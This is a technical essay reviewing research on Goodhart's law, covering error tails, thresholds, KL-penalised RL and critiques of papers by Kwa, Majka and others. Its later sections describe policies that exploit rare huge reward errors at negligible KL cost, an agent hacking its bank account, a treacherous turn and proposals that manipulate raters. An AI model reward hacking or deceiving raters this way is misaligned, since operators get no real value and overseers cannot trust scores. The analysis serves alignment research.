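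Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove a general version for true values with a lower and an upper limit. The result depends on how steeply the log density of the error falls far out in its upper tail. If the steepness grows without bound, the options with the highest scores are close to the best possible. If it settles at a positive number, true value reaches a plateau. If it shrinks to zero, the expected true value returns to its average. Their simulations with Laplace errors found plateaus and no statistically supported fall in true value, as the theorem predicts.

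### When a higher score is never a bad sign

When the error has an exponential tail, the expected true value can stop rising as the score increases, but it does not fall. More generally, if the error is independent of the true value V and has a log-concave density, a higher score never lowers the expected true value, whatever the distribution of V.

A density is *log-concave* if the graph of its logarithm never bends upwards. The Gaussian is log-concave because its log density is a downward-opening parabola, and the exponential is log-concave because its log density is a straight line. *Log-Concavity and Strong Log-Concavity* (Saumard and Wellner, 2014) also lists the uniform, Laplace and logistic distributions. Power laws are not log-concave because their log density falls more and more slowly in the tail. Densities with two separate peaks are not log-concave either.

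To see why the condition works, suppose a score of 4 came from either a good option with value 3 and error 1, or an ordinary option with value 0 and error 4. A score of 5 would require one more unit of error in either case. With a log-concave density, going from an error of 4 to an error of 5 reduces the density by at least as large a factor as going from 1 to 2. The higher score therefore raises the odds of the good option or leaves them unchanged.

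The proof applies this reasoning to all values at once. Raising the score from u to u + d multiplies the relative probability of each true value v by

f_X(u + d − v) / f_X(u − v).

The logarithm of this ratio is the change in log f_X over an interval of length d that starts at u − v. Because log f_X is concave, this change increases or stays the same as the interval moves left. A larger v moves the interval left, so the ratio also increases or stays the same as v increases. Reweighting the probabilities of V by this ratio therefore cannot lower the average of V or of any increasing function of V, so the result does not depend on the scale used to measure value.

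If nothing is known about V, the requirement that the error density be log-concave cannot be weakened. Gui and colleagues prove that for any reasonably smooth error density that is not log-concave, there is a distribution of V with only two possible values for which a higher score sometimes means a lower expected V. If more is known about V, other errors can also be safe, such as the small bounded errors that do no harm when V is Gaussian.

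The result is closely related to a theorem that Efron proved in 1965. In Saumard and Wellner's statement of it, if two independent variables have log-concave densities, the expected value of any function that increases in both variables never falls as their sum rises. Applied to value and error, the theorem implies that neither expected true value nor expected error falls as the score rises, so each extra point of score adds between 0 and 1 points of true value on average. Saumard and Wellner (2017) later described other conditions that give the same conclusion.

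All three examiners' errors are log-concave, so skewness alone does not make a higher score predict a lower true value on average, but a skewed error with two peaks can. Suppose an examiner's errors are Gaussian with standard deviation 0.5, except that a clerk mistakenly adds 5 marks to one candidate in twenty, chosen at random. True values are again Gaussian with standard deviation 1.

| Threshold | Candidates kept | Average true value |
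|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 18% | 1.04 |
| 3 | 5.2% | 0.25 |
| 5 | 2.5% | 0.71 |

Raising the threshold from 1.25 to 3 removes most of the candidates who earned their marks, and about 93% of those who remain are there because of the clerk's mistake. The average true value rises again at a threshold of 5, which selects the better candidates among those who benefited from the mistake. The error is independent of true value and has tails as thin as a Gaussian's.

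### Skewness and the KL penalty

When value V and error X are independent, exponential tilting leaves them independent, unlike a threshold. The weight exp(U/β) equals exp(V/β) × exp(X/β), so tilting changes each distribution separately.

The *cumulant generating function* of a variable Y, K_Y(t) = log E[exp(tY)], gives the results directly. Its first derivative at t is the average of Y after tilting by exp(tY). After optimisation,

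E[V] = K_V′(1/β) and E[X] = K_X′(1/β).

The error does not appear in the first expression, so at a fixed β, two reward models with very different independent errors yield the same true value, as long as an optimal policy exists for both.

True value also never falls as β is lowered, whatever the shape of the independent error, because the slope of K_V′ is the variance of V after tilting, which cannot be negative. The dips in the examples of the clerk and of the two examiners who were always 3 marks out therefore come from the threshold. With a threshold, 5 extra marks make no difference to a candidate who would have passed anyway, but they can make a poor candidate pass. With tilting, 5 extra marks multiply a candidate's chances by exp(5/β), whether the candidate is good or poor.

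The cost of the error appears in the KL divergence instead. For a tilted distribution, the divergence is E[U]/β − K_U(1/β), with E[U] taken after tilting, and it splits into a part spent on V and a part spent on X. Let κ₃ be the third central moment, the average cubed distance from the mean, which is positive for the right-skewed examiner and negative for the left-skewed one. Expanding K to third order, with the average error set to zero before selection, gives

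E[X] ≈ Var(X)/β + κ₃(X)/(2β²),

KL ≈ Var(U)/(2β²) + κ₃(U)/(3β³).

The first term in each line is the Gaussian result. Skewness appears in the second term, so its effect is small when β is large and grows as β falls.

For the three examiners, κ₃(X) is 2 (right-skewed error), 0 (Gaussian) and −2 (left-skewed). At β = 2, the true value rises by 0.5 in all three cases. The exact shortfall is 1.0 with the right-skewed error, 0.5 with the Gaussian and 0.33 with the left-skewed one, and the KL divergence is 0.43, 0.25 and 0.20 nats, respectively. The third-order approximation gives shortfalls of 0.75 for the right-skewed error and 0.25 for the left-skewed one, so it is already rough at β = 2.

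In practice, as Kwa and colleagues note, developers often adjust β during training to keep the KL divergence near a target. The shape of the error then does affect the true value obtained. For a Gaussian V, solving the expansion for β at a given KL divergence gives

gain in V ≈ ρ × σ_V × √(2KL) − (2/3) × κ₃(X) × Var(V)/Var(U)² × KL.

The first term is the square-root law from the Gaussian case, and the second corrects for skewness. For the examiners, the formula becomes √KL − KL/3 with the right-skewed error and √KL + KL/3 with the left-skewed one. The exact gains in true value are as follows.

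| KL divergence (nats) | Right-skewed error | Gaussian error | Left-skewed error | Tilting on true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 1.41 | 1.80 | 2.00 |
| 8 | 0.91 | 2.83 | 3.80 | 4.00 |

The three errors are in the opposite order when ranked by how much the average score rises. At 8 nats, it has risen by 10.9 with the right-skewed error, 5.7 with the Gaussian and 4.6 with the left-skewed.

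With the right-skewed error, the gain in true value approaches 1 as the KL divergence grows but never reaches it. A threshold produces the same plateau. For any β above 1, the gain in true value is 1/β. When β is 1 or less, the average of exp(U/β) is infinite, so no optimal policy exists.

This example also limits the theorem of Kwa and colleagues that true value can become arbitrarily large when the error is light-tailed and independent. The theorem assumes that an optimal policy exists at every positive β. That assumption fails for an exponential tail, even though their definition counts it as light. Their corresponding theorem for thresholds excludes exponential tails by requiring the error's tail to shrink faster than any exponential.

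## What happens when the error is heavy-tailed?

If the error has a much heavier tail than the true value, moderate selection raises the average true value of the options kept, but as the threshold rises further, that average falls back towards the average of all options. With Gaussian errors, it can keep growing steadily. Errors with an exponential tail are the borderline case, where it levels off.

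### One very large part instead of two moderate ones

With Gaussian value and error, a high score most probably combines a fairly high value with a fairly high error. With heavy tails, it most probably combines an extreme value or error with an ordinary amount of the other. Suppose value and error each have a density proportional to 1/(1 + |x|)⁴, which gives a power-law tail with index 3. A score of 20 could come from a value of 10 and an error of 10, or from a value of 0 and an error of 20. In the second combination, the density of the error is lower by a factor of 13, but the density of the value is higher by a factor of nearly 15,000. The second combination is therefore about 1,100 times more probable.

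*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* illustrates the change with a contour plot of true value against error. Each contour joins equally probable combinations of the two, and all combinations with the same score lie on a diagonal line. The most probable combination for that score is the point where the diagonal touches the innermost contour it reaches.

For Gaussians with equal variances, the contours are circles, and the diagonal reaches its innermost contour halfway between the axes. If both densities fall off exponentially, the contours between the axes are straight lines parallel to the diagonal, so every split of the score is equally probable. This is the boundary between convex and concave contours. With heavier tails, the contours bend inwards like the sides of a four-pointed star, and the diagonal reaches its innermost contour at the star's points, where the score is almost all value or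 almost all error.

If value and error have identical heavy tails, a very high score comes almost entirely from value in about half of the options that reach it, and almost entirely from error in the rest. The average true value is still half the score, as with Gaussians of equal variance, but hardly any option is close to that average.

In the post's next example, both tails are heavy, but the 99th percentile of error is twice that of true value. At very high scores, nearly every option scored that high because of its error, and the expected true value returns to what it was before selection.

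### The conditions for a return to the average

Kwa and colleagues prove a general version of this for thresholds. Value and error must be independent, and three conditions must hold:

1. The true value has a finite mean.
2. The error is subexponential, as power-law and log-normal errors are.
3. For some p greater than 1, tᵖ × P(V > t)/P(X > t) goes to zero as t grows.

Then E[V | U ≥ t] approaches E[V] as the threshold t rises.

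The third condition requires options with true values above t to be rarer than options with errors above t, by a factor that grows faster than t. Otherwise, even a few of these high-value options could keep the average true value up, because each adds about t to the total for the options kept. A Gaussian or bounded true value meets the condition whenever the error has a power-law or log-normal tail.

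The proof divides true values into four ranges and shows that none of them can keep the average up. The boundaries depend on a distance h that grows much more slowly than t. In the paper's illustration, t is 25 and h is 4.

- **Values between −4 and 4.** These options need an error of roughly t to pass. A heavy tail is so flat at that distance that they all pass almost equally often, and selection barely changes their average. If the threshold is 1,000 and the error has a power-law tail with index 3, an option with a value of 4 is only 1.2% more likely to pass than one with a value of 0.
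- **Values below −4.** Few options are this bad, and they pass less often than the rest.
- **Values between 4 and 21.** These options need a fairly large value and a fairly large error. When a subexponential error contributes to a large sum, one part almost always supplies nearly all of it, so such combinations are too rare to matter.
- **Values above 21.** These options need little or no help from the error, but the third condition makes them too rare to affect the average.

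As t and h grow, the range around zero includes nearly the whole population, so the options that pass are close to a random sample except for their enormous errors.

### When true value keeps growing

Kwa and colleagues also prove a result in the other direction. Suppose that P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) goes to zero as t grows, as it does for Gaussian errors. If the true value V is independent of the error X, has a finite mean and has no upper limit, then E[V | U ≥ t] grows without limit, whatever the shape of V's tail.

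For any target c, the proof compares options worth less than c with options worth more than c + 1. To pass a threshold t, the first group needs errors above t − c, while the second can pass with errors at least one unit smaller. With a standard Gaussian error, c = 2 and t = 10, errors above 8 are about 2,000 times rarer than errors above 7. At t = 20, errors above 18 are about 40 million times rarer than errors above 17. As t rises, the first group's share of the selection therefore shrinks toward zero, and the average value of the selected options eventually exceeds c. This holds for every c, so the average grows without bound.

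A heavy-tailed error does not by itself stop true value from growing, because the true value may have an even heavier tail. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* points out that value and error can then swap places in the first theorem. Under strict selection, the average *error* returns to its mean, and all of the extra score is true value.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* analyzes the cases between these extremes where value and error both follow power laws. Let a be the tail index of the error and b the tail index of the true value, where a larger index means a thinner tail.

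| Tail indices | Average true value under strict selection |
|---|---|
| b below a | Grows in proportion to the score |
| b between a and a + 1 | Grows without limit, but more slowly than the score |
| b above a + 1 | Returns to the average of all options |

If b is a + ½, for instance, the average true value grows like the square root of the threshold. According to the paper's theorem, the correlation between score and true value among the top scorers is negative whenever b exceeds a, but the proof establishes the sign only when b exceeds a + 1. In the middle row, the paper's formulas give a positive correlation that shrinks towards zero.

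If the error and the value have equal tail indices, the outcome depends on their relative scale. With both indices at 3 and errors twice as large as values, a very high score is eight times as likely to come from the error as from the value. True value then averages about a ninth of the score, so it keeps growing as the score rises.

### Why an independent error cannot make selection worse than chance

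If the error is independent of the true value, options with proxy scores above a threshold are never worse on average than options picked at random. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* leaves the short proof as an exercise.

Let s(v) be the probability that an option with true value v passes. An option with a higher true value needs a smaller error, so s(v) never falls as v rises. The gain from selection is

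E[V | U ≥ t] − E[V] = Cov(V, s(V)) / P(U ≥ t).

To find the sign of the covariance, draw two options at random, with true values V and V′. The covariance is half the average of

(V − V′) × (s(V) − s(V′)).

If V is larger than V′, neither bracket is negative, and if V is smaller, neither is positive. The product and the gain are therefore never negative.

The proof also covers best-of-n, exponential tilting and any other rule under which a higher score never lowers an option's chance of selection. It does not cover a rule that selects options with one particular score. In the earlier example of the clerk who adds 5 marks to one candidate in twenty, a candidate who scores exactly 3.5 has an expected true value of −0.17, below the average of 0 for all candidates. This is because most candidates with that score are below average and received the extra marks.

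When the error is independent and heavy-tailed, selecting too strictly can lose everything that milder selection gained, but the result is no worse than a random draw, apart from the effort of examining all the options.

### True values with a ceiling

*On Goodhart's law* also takes true values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and adds three kinds of error to them.

#### Exponential errors

The exponential error produces the plateau described earlier, but the paper's formula for where the plateau begins has a mistake. The paper defines ε as the standard deviation of the error divided by that of the true value. The true value is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so its variance is 1/12 and the error's standard deviation should be ε/√12. The paper treats the variance as 1 and then uses ε × √12, which makes the errors twelve times too large.

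If score and true value have a correlation of 0.9, ε is 0.48. By the paper's formula, the plateau would begin once the selector keeps the top 75%, where the average true value is only 0.55. With the right constant, it begins at about the top 14%, where the average is 0.86.

#### Power-law errors

With a power-law error, the average true value rises, falls, and eventually returns to 0.5. The correlation between score and true value among the top scorers also turns negative. According to the paper, this happens because options with lower true value need larger errors to pass the threshold, and so exceed it by more on average. If the threshold is 10 and the error has a tail index of 3, an option worth 1 needs an error of at least 9, and one worth 0 needs an error of at least 10. With this tail, errors above a large x exceed it by x/2 on average. Among the options that pass, those worth 1 therefore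 score 14.5 on average, while those worth 0 score 15.

An exponential error overshoots by the same amount at every distance, so the correlation is zero. With a Gaussian error, the overshoot shrinks as the distance grows, so better options still score higher. For small power-law errors with an index near 3, the paper finds that the correlation can fall to about −0.5.

The paper suggests that keeping a smaller fraction of options than ε may be counterproductive. By that rule, a correlation of 0.9 would justify narrowing the options no further than about the top 49%, and a correlation of 0.99 no further than the top 14%. Keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

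A direct calculation suggests that these limits are much too cautious. Take a correlation of 0.9 and a power-law error with index 3:

| Options kept | Average true value |
|---|---|
| All | 0.50 |
| Top 49% | 0.74 |
| Top 12% | 0.89 |
| Top 1% | 0.77 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.65 |

The average peaks when the selector keeps about 12%, and even the top 1% are better on average than the top 49%. The warning is right that stricter selection does harm past some point. But the warning is based on an approximation for very small errors, in which the best fraction is only roughly proportional to ε, and the constant of proportionality makes a large difference here.

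#### Log-normal errors

For log-normal errors, the paper has numerical results but no theorem. With ε set to 1/4, the average true value appears to rise, fall, and then rise again to a higher level than before, which the paper calls a "double descent". With ε set to 1/16, the average levels off before rising again instead of falling. According to the paper, rounding of very small probabilities made some of the results noisy.

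Any second rise in the average true value must be temporary. A log-normal error is subexponential and the true value is bounded, so by Kwa and colleagues' theorem the average has to return to 0.5.

The hazard rate, used earlier for scores, can also be computed for the error to narrow down further where the average true value rises and falls. An option scores exactly t only if its error is between t − 1 and t. Raising the threshold t increases the average true value if the error's hazard rate rises throughout that range, and decreases it if the hazard rate falls throughout. A log-normal hazard rate rises to a single peak and then declines. With the paper's settings for ε = 1/4, the peak is at an error of about 2.4, so the average true value rises until the threshold reaches about 2.4 and falls once it passes about 3.4. Any dip and second rise would both have to occur between those two thresholds.

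### Weak, strong, benign and infinite

Researchers' names for these outcomes have shifted. *On Goodhart's law* (2024) bases them mostly on the correlation between score and true value among the top scorers. This correlation is near zero in "weak" Goodhart and negative in "strong" Goodhart, where further selection does harm. In "infinite" Goodhart, the expected true value falls without limit.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) instead define the terms mainly by where the expected true value ends up. They call Goodhart "benign" if this value still approaches its maximum, "weak" if it stays lower, and "strong" if it approaches its minimum. They speak of "no Goodhart" if the value approaches its maximum and the correlation also stays positive.

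The same case can therefore have a different name in each paper.

| Case | Under strict selection | 2024 name | 2025 name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian value, independent Gaussian error | True value grows without limit | Weak | Benign |
| Uniform value, independent exponential error | True value reaches a plateau | Weak | Weak |
| Uniform value, independent power-law error | True value returns to its average | Strong | Weak |
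| Unbounded losses, with the heaviest error tails on the worst options | True value falls without limit | Infinite | Strong |

An independent error can never produce strong Goodhart in the 2025 sense, because selection cannot push the average below that of a random draw.

"Catastrophic" also has two meanings. Kwa and colleagues use it to mean that the expected true value returns to the average. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) uses it to mean that the expected true value falls without limit, but keeps the 2024 meaning of "strong".

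Maier and colleagues argue that strong Goodhart is a plausible default for general-purpose AI systems under continued optimisation. They say that avoiding it requires an error with a thinner tail than the true value, which they consider unlikely when human preferences are complex and the proxy omits much of them. This requirement is too strict for independent errors. A Gaussian error has a thicker tail than a true value confined between 0 and 1, yet strict selection still brings the true value close to 1. Maier and colleagues are more convincing when they say that developers cannot know in advance where the harm begins, because nobody can write down the true goal and measure the error against it.

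### Rare large errors

If the outcome depends on how heavy the tails are, one remedy is to use a judge whose errors are light-tailed. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* recommends this for a plan in which an AI system proposes research on AI safety and people keep the proposals they rate highest. If the raters' errors are heavy-tailed and the quality of proposals is not, the highest-rated proposals would be no better than random ones. Since nobody knows how heavy the tail of quality is, the post concludes that the safe course is to make the rating errors light-tailed. A review posted beneath it objects that the raters' errors would not resemble independent noise, since a proposal might contain manipulation that fools the rater.

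Even when errors are independent, a light tail is not enough. Suppose candidates' true values are Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The interviewer's error is Gaussian with standard deviation 1 in 99% of cases, but in the other 1%, chosen at random, its standard deviation is 10. This error still meets the definition of light-tailed, because far enough out its tail behaves like that of a Gaussian with standard deviation 10.

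The expected true value at each score is a weighted average of two values, half the score if the error is ordinary and 1/101 of the score if it is rare. The weights depend on how probable the score is in each case.

| Score | Chance that the error is a rare one | Expected true value at that score | Average true value at or above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3% | 1.48 | 1.45 |
| 4 | 6.7% | 1.87 | 0.95 |
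| 5 | 39% | 1.53 | 0.27 |
| 6 | 91% | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| 8 | 99.99% | 0.08 | 0.14 |

An employer who keeps every candidate scoring at least 3 takes the top 2% and gets almost the best average true value available from any practical threshold. Raising the threshold to 5 keeps the top 0.3% and loses more than four fifths of the gain. The Gaussian shrinkage formula, applied with the overall variance of the error, does not predict this loss. It gives a true value of 1.0 at a score of 3, which is too low, and 2.7 at a score of 8, which is far too high.

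In the limit, Kwa and colleagues' theorem for light-tailed errors applies, and true value grows without bound. But the expected true value at a given score first rises to 1.90, then falls, and doesn't return to 1.90 until the score reaches about 192. Fewer than one candidate in 10⁸⁰ would score that high.

Making the large errors rarer helps less than one might expect. For candidates with ordinary errors, the log probability density of a score u is u²/4 nats below its value at zero. For candidates with large errors, the log density starts about 6.6 nats lower, because these errors are rare and their density is thinly spread, but it then falls by only u²/202. A score of about 5.2 is equally likely to come from either kind of error. If large errors occurred once in a million candidates instead of once in a hundred, that score would rise only to about 8.0.

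A spot check would not reliably reveal the problem either. An employer who somehow learned the exact errors in 50 interviews would have a 60% chance of finding none of the rare ones.

An error whose tail is heavy by definition can still be harmless in practice. In one example from *On Goodhart's law*, the error has a power-law tail with index 2.5, the true value has one with index 6, and the error's standard deviation is 1/256 of the true value's. Strict selection eventually destroys the gain in true value, but the harm appears only when the selector keeps about one option in four million.

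## Does a KL penalty protect against heavy-tailed errors?

A KL penalty does not by itself protect against heavy-tailed errors. With such errors, some policies reach an arbitrarily high average score while staying arbitrarily close to the starting model in KL divergence, and their true value may be no higher than the starting model's. This cannot happen when errors are light-tailed, because a small KL divergence then allows only a small gain in score.

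Developers use the KL penalty because they do not trust the reward model on outputs unlike those it learned from. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in their survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that a policy trained on the score alone may drift far from the starting model and exploit the reward model's weaknesses instead of giving better answers. Training therefore maximises the expected score minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model. As Kwa and colleagues describe it, developers hope that the reward model's errors are small enough near the starting model for its scores to improve the policy.

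A KL penalty may not protect against heavy-tailed errors, because a very rare output adds little to the KL divergence, which is an average, but can add a lot to the expected score. For example, an output that appears one time in a million and scores 100 million adds 100 to the expected score.

### Any gain in score for almost no KL divergence

Theorem 1 of Kwa and colleagues makes this precise. Let X be a heavy-tailed error with mean 0 under the starting model, and let T(t) be the probability that X exceeds t. For any target gain c and high threshold t, we can construct a new distribution by multiplying the probabilities of all errors above t by one factor, so that they add up to c/t. We then scale down the probabilities of all other errors by another factor to keep the total at 1.

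The mean rises by at least about c. The change moves a probability of c/t − T(t) from errors that average less than 0 to errors that average more than t, so the new mean is at least

(c/t − T(t)) × t = c − t × T(t).

Because the error has a finite mean, t × T(t) goes to zero as t grows.

The KL divergence, meanwhile, goes to zero. Each side of the threshold has a single factor, so the divergence is

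KL = (c/t) × log[(c/t)/T(t)] + (1 − c/t) × log[(1 − c/t)/(1 − T(t))].

The part for errors below t vanishes as t grows, since both 1 − c/t and 1 − T(t) approach 1. The part for errors above t is at most (c/t) × log(1/T(t)), because c/t is less than 1. A heavy tail shrinks more slowly than every exponential, so for any positive number a, T(t) is eventually larger than exp(−a × t). Then log(1/T(t)) is less than a × t, and this part is less than a × c. Since a can be as small as we like, the KL divergence goes to zero. This holds for any c, so the gain can be as large as we like.

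If the error follows a power law with tail index 3, the probability that it exceeds x is 1/x³ for every x above 1. Its mean is 1.5 instead of 0, but that doesn't matter here. Errors above a threshold t average 1.5t.

| Errors made more common | Frequency before | Frequency after | Gain in average score | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1,000 | 1 in 10⁹ | 1% | 15 | 0.15 |
| Above 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0003 |
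| Above 1,000,000,000 | 1 in 10²⁷ | 0.0001% | 1,500 | 0.00005 |

For comparison, raising the mean of a Gaussian error with the same variance, 0.75, by 15 would take 150 nats of KL divergence, even with exponential tilting, which minimizes the divergence required. For an exponential error with that variance, it would take about 14 nats.

Increasing the penalty coefficient β does not solve the problem. Even if β were a million, a policy that made errors larger than a billion more common would gain 1,500 points of score and incur a penalty of only about 47. For any β, every policy can be improved on, so the objective has no maximum.

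### Light tails limit the gain

Kwa and colleagues prove in Theorem 2 that, for light-tailed quantities, limiting the KL divergence limits how large the mean can get, and that the mean returns to its starting value as the divergence goes to zero. Their proof uses Lagrange multipliers, but there is a shorter one.

Let Q be the starting distribution of X, with mean 0, and P any other distribution. The KL divergence from P to a tilted version of Q, with weights exp(sX), cannot be negative. Writing it out gives, for every positive s,

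E_P[X] ≤ (KL(P‖Q) + K_X(s)) / s,

where K_X(s) is the cumulant generating function log E[exp(sX)] under Q. If X is light-tailed, K_X(s) is finite for small enough s, so the right side is a finite limit on the mean. If KL also goes to zero, choosing s equal to its square root makes the right side go to zero too. The same argument applied to −X limits how far the mean can fall, provided the lower tail is light as well.

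For a Gaussian, K_X(s) is σ²s²/2, and the best choice of s gives Mroueh's limit of σ × √(2KL). If the error is heavy-tailed, K_X(s) is infinite for every positive s, so the inequality gives no limit.

### From scores to language models

Theorem 1 concerns a distribution of numbers, whereas training changes a model that writes text one token at a time. Theorem 3 extends the result to such models, using the facts that appending each token to the text is deterministic and that the score depends only on the finished text.

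Of all the texts the model might write, we multiply the probabilities of those scoring above t by one factor and the rest by another, as before. Texts with the same score keep the same relative probabilities, so the KL divergence between the new and original distributions of texts equals the divergence between the corresponding distributions of scores. By Theorem 1, that divergence goes to zero.

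A policy that produces this new distribution always exists. It samples each token from the new distribution's conditional probabilities given the text so far. Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the text's new probability. The per-token divergences add up to the divergence for the whole text, so a penalty on the average divergence per token is no harder to satisfy.

A model with a finite vocabulary and a length limit can produce only finitely many texts, so its scores have a maximum and, strictly speaking, cannot be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues treat a distribution as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over its range. A maximum does limit how small the KL divergence can be for a given gain. If no error exceeds 1,000,000, a gain of 15 requires errors near the maximum in at least about one output in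 70,000.

The theorem also applies to some alternatives to the usual penalty. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan proposed comparing the states that two policies reach instead of the actions they take, since a policy that is only slightly more likely to make one sharp turn can drive a car off a cliff. Kwa and colleagues reply that the weakness remains if the comparison still uses KL divergence. In the proof above, even the distribution of finished texts hardly changes.

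### What happens to true value

Corollary 1 applies the limit for light tails to the true value V. Suppose V is light-tailed under the starting model but reward errors make the score heavy-tailed. Then, as the KL divergence goes to zero, the score can grow without limit while the expected true value approaches "a value no higher than the base policy".

If V is Gaussian with standard deviation 1, the policy that makes errors above 1,000,000 more common raises the score by 15 points but cannot change true value by more than 0.024. This limit holds whether or not V and X are independent. It follows from the KL divergence alone, because the distribution of V cannot change by more than the policy does.

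"No higher than" includes the possibility that true value falls. If V has a light upper tail but a heavy lower one, as when rare outputs cause disasters of unlimited size, true value can fall without limit even when the KL divergence is tiny. If V has a heavy upper tail, true value can also rise without limit at a tiny KL divergence. In the discussion below *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a 2024 post with an earlier version of these results, a co-author says that when value and error are both heavy-tailed, the expected true value "could be anything".

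The post gives the example of an autonomous agent trained to maximise its expected wealth. Its best policy might include a tiny chance of hacking its bank account or causing hyperinflation, which would make its nominal wealth enormous without benefiting its operators nearly as much. The agent would behave just like the starting model most of the time.

This pattern resembles a *treacherous turn*, in which an AI system with hidden aims behaves well until it has a good chance of taking control. The post treats the two as very different. A system planning to take control would choose when to act so as to maximise its chance of success, whereas here the rate of extreme actions comes from the trade-off between score and KL divergence. The policy needs no hidden aims or awareness of its situation.

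### Light-tailed, independent errors

Theorem 4 shows that if V and X are independent and light-tailed, V has no upper limit, and the score has a continuous distribution, then the expected true value of the optimal policy grows without limit as β goes to zero.

The printed proof is circular. It splits the expected true value at the median score and then takes half the limit of E[V] to be infinite, which is what it set out to show. The factorised tilt from the discussion of skewness gives a sound argument. With independent errors, the optimal policy reweights V by exp(V/β) regardless of X, so its expected true value is K_V′(1/β). K_V is convex and equals zero at zero, so its slope at 1/β is at least β × K_V(1/β). For any level c,

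K_V(1/β) ≥ log[P(V > c) × exp(c/β)] = c/β + log P(V > c).

It follows that

E[V] after optimisation ≥ c − β × log(1/P(V > c)).

As β goes to zero, the deduction disappears, so the expected true value eventually exceeds any number below c. This holds for every c because V has no upper limit.

The argument assumes that an optimal policy exists at every β, which requires the error's tail to be lighter than every exponential. If the tail shrinks like exp(−λx), there is no optimal policy once 1/β reaches λ, as with the right-skewed examiner.

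Independence is harder to defend. Kwa and colleagues say that real errors seem to violate it and that obvious ways of weakening it make the theorems false. In their counterexample, V is a standard Gaussian, and the error is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation 2 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The error is therefore light-tailed and averages zero at every value of V.

By direct calculation, the expected true value in this example goes to 1 as the threshold gets stricter, not to 0 as they state. Only options with V between −1 and 1 have large errors. Among these, options with V near 1 need slightly smaller errors to pass, and for Gaussian errors this advantage grows without limit as the threshold rises. The counterexample still works because the expected true value levels off at 1 even though V has no maximum. The same ceiling applies under a KL penalty. At β =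 0.1, the expected true value is 0.89, whereas it would reach 10 if the error were independent of V.

### Would training find such policies?

The theorems show that bad policies with a low KL divergence exist, but not that training leads to them. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that these are only one family of high-scoring policies and that the outcome depends on how training proceeds. They think it more likely that score and KL divergence both grow without limit, in which case true value might grow too.

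Simple cases support them when β is fixed. Suppose that the power-law errors with index 3 stop at 1,000,000, so that an optimal policy exists, and that V is an independent Gaussian with standard deviation 1. At β = 1, the optimal policy gives almost every output an error within a few points of 1,000,000, with a KL divergence of about 54 nats. A policy that gives 1% of outputs errors above 1,000 gains only 15 points, so a capable optimiser would not settle on it. Under the optimal policy, true value still rises by 1, exactly as it would without any error.

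That last result depends heavily on independence. It assumes that outputs the score overrates by a million are otherwise ordinary. In the discussion of the post, the author who replied expects that errors will not be independent of true value. The result would then depend mostly on how good the outputs with extreme errors are, and the author says that a random outcome overrated by "10 trillion points" does not sound especially good.

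#### A fixed KL budget

Kwa and colleagues think failure is more likely if developers cap the KL divergence or keep adjusting β to hold it near a target. True value then cannot grow without limit, and they expect it to end up close to where it started. In their toy model, a policy can adjust the quality of its answers, how often it exploits an error, and how large the exploited errors are. Once the exploited errors are large, exploiting them less often lowers the score a lot, while reducing quality lowers it only a little. The policy therefore reduces quality to keep its KL divergence down.

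In the example with errors up to 1,000,000, when KL is limited to 2 nats, the best policy gives about 5% of its outputs errors close to the maximum and raises true value by only about 0.00004. Optimizing true value alone under the same limit would raise it by 2. To hold KL at 2 nats, developers would need to raise β to about 24,000, which would leave almost no incentive to improve true value.

If errors had no maximum, this outcome would not be inevitable. A policy could use a tiny part of its budget on extremely rare, enormous errors and the rest on quality. Its score could then still be arbitrarily high, and true value would rise by nearly 2. The paper's expectation is therefore a judgement about which direction training takes, not a theorem.

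#### A bounded function of the expected score

Failure is nearly certain if training maximises a bounded function of the *expected* score, minus the KL penalty. Suppose the function is the sigmoid 1/(1 + exp(−x)), which rises from 0 towards 1, with β = 1 and a starting model whose average score is 0. Making errors above 1,000,000 more common then yields an objective of 0.9997, compared with 0.53 for the best policy that improves only a standard Gaussian true value.

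More generally, the objective can get arbitrarily close to 1 but never exceed it. A policy whose objective is within δ of 1 must have a KL divergence of at most δ/β, so the bound for light tails keeps its true value near the starting value. Applying a bounded function to *each* score before averaging instead prevents any single output from adding much to the average. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* lists this as one way to prevent the problem.

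#### Extreme outputs during training

A commenter on the post raised the more practical objection that reinforcement learning has to try an output before it can learn that the output scores well. If a few extreme outputs score highly enough to change the policy, they should also stand out in the training data.

The calculations support the commenter's view. In the power-law example, errors above 1,000 occur once in a billion outputs under the starting model, so ten million samples would have a 1% chance of including one. Training would probably have to reach them through smaller errors, and the rise in scores would be visible. If a policy exploited errors above 1,000,000 once in 100,000 outputs, someone who read 1,000 outputs would have a 1% chance of seeing one, but a search of the recorded scores would easily find them.

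The commenter described one exception, in which a model might come to pursue its reward signal as a goal, work out how the reward is calculated, and produce extreme outputs that it had never tried in training. The commenter called this story much more specific and speculative. The author who replied accepted the criticism and revised a claim to say that such policies might be "difficult", rather than "impossible", to tell from the starting model. The author still worried about future training methods that optimise better or happen inside the model, where people could not look for outliers, but had no particular sense that the field was moving that way.

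#### Later theory and experiments

In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) derive the exact gain in score of the optimal policy, when one exists. The gain is β times the sum of the KL divergence from the optimal policy to the starting model and the KL divergence in the opposite direction. They present this as disproving the square-root law, but for Gaussian scores the two divergences are equal and the formula reduces to σ × √(2KL).

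They say that their result holds for any distribution of rewards, but it requires the average of exp(U/β) to be finite. For a score with a heavy upper tail, this average is infinite at every β. Their method for estimating the best possible trade-off would not reveal the problem, because it relies on samples from the starting model. Among 10,000 draws from the power-law error with index 3, the largest is typically about 25, so the estimated limit on the gain would be of that size, although the true gain has no limit.

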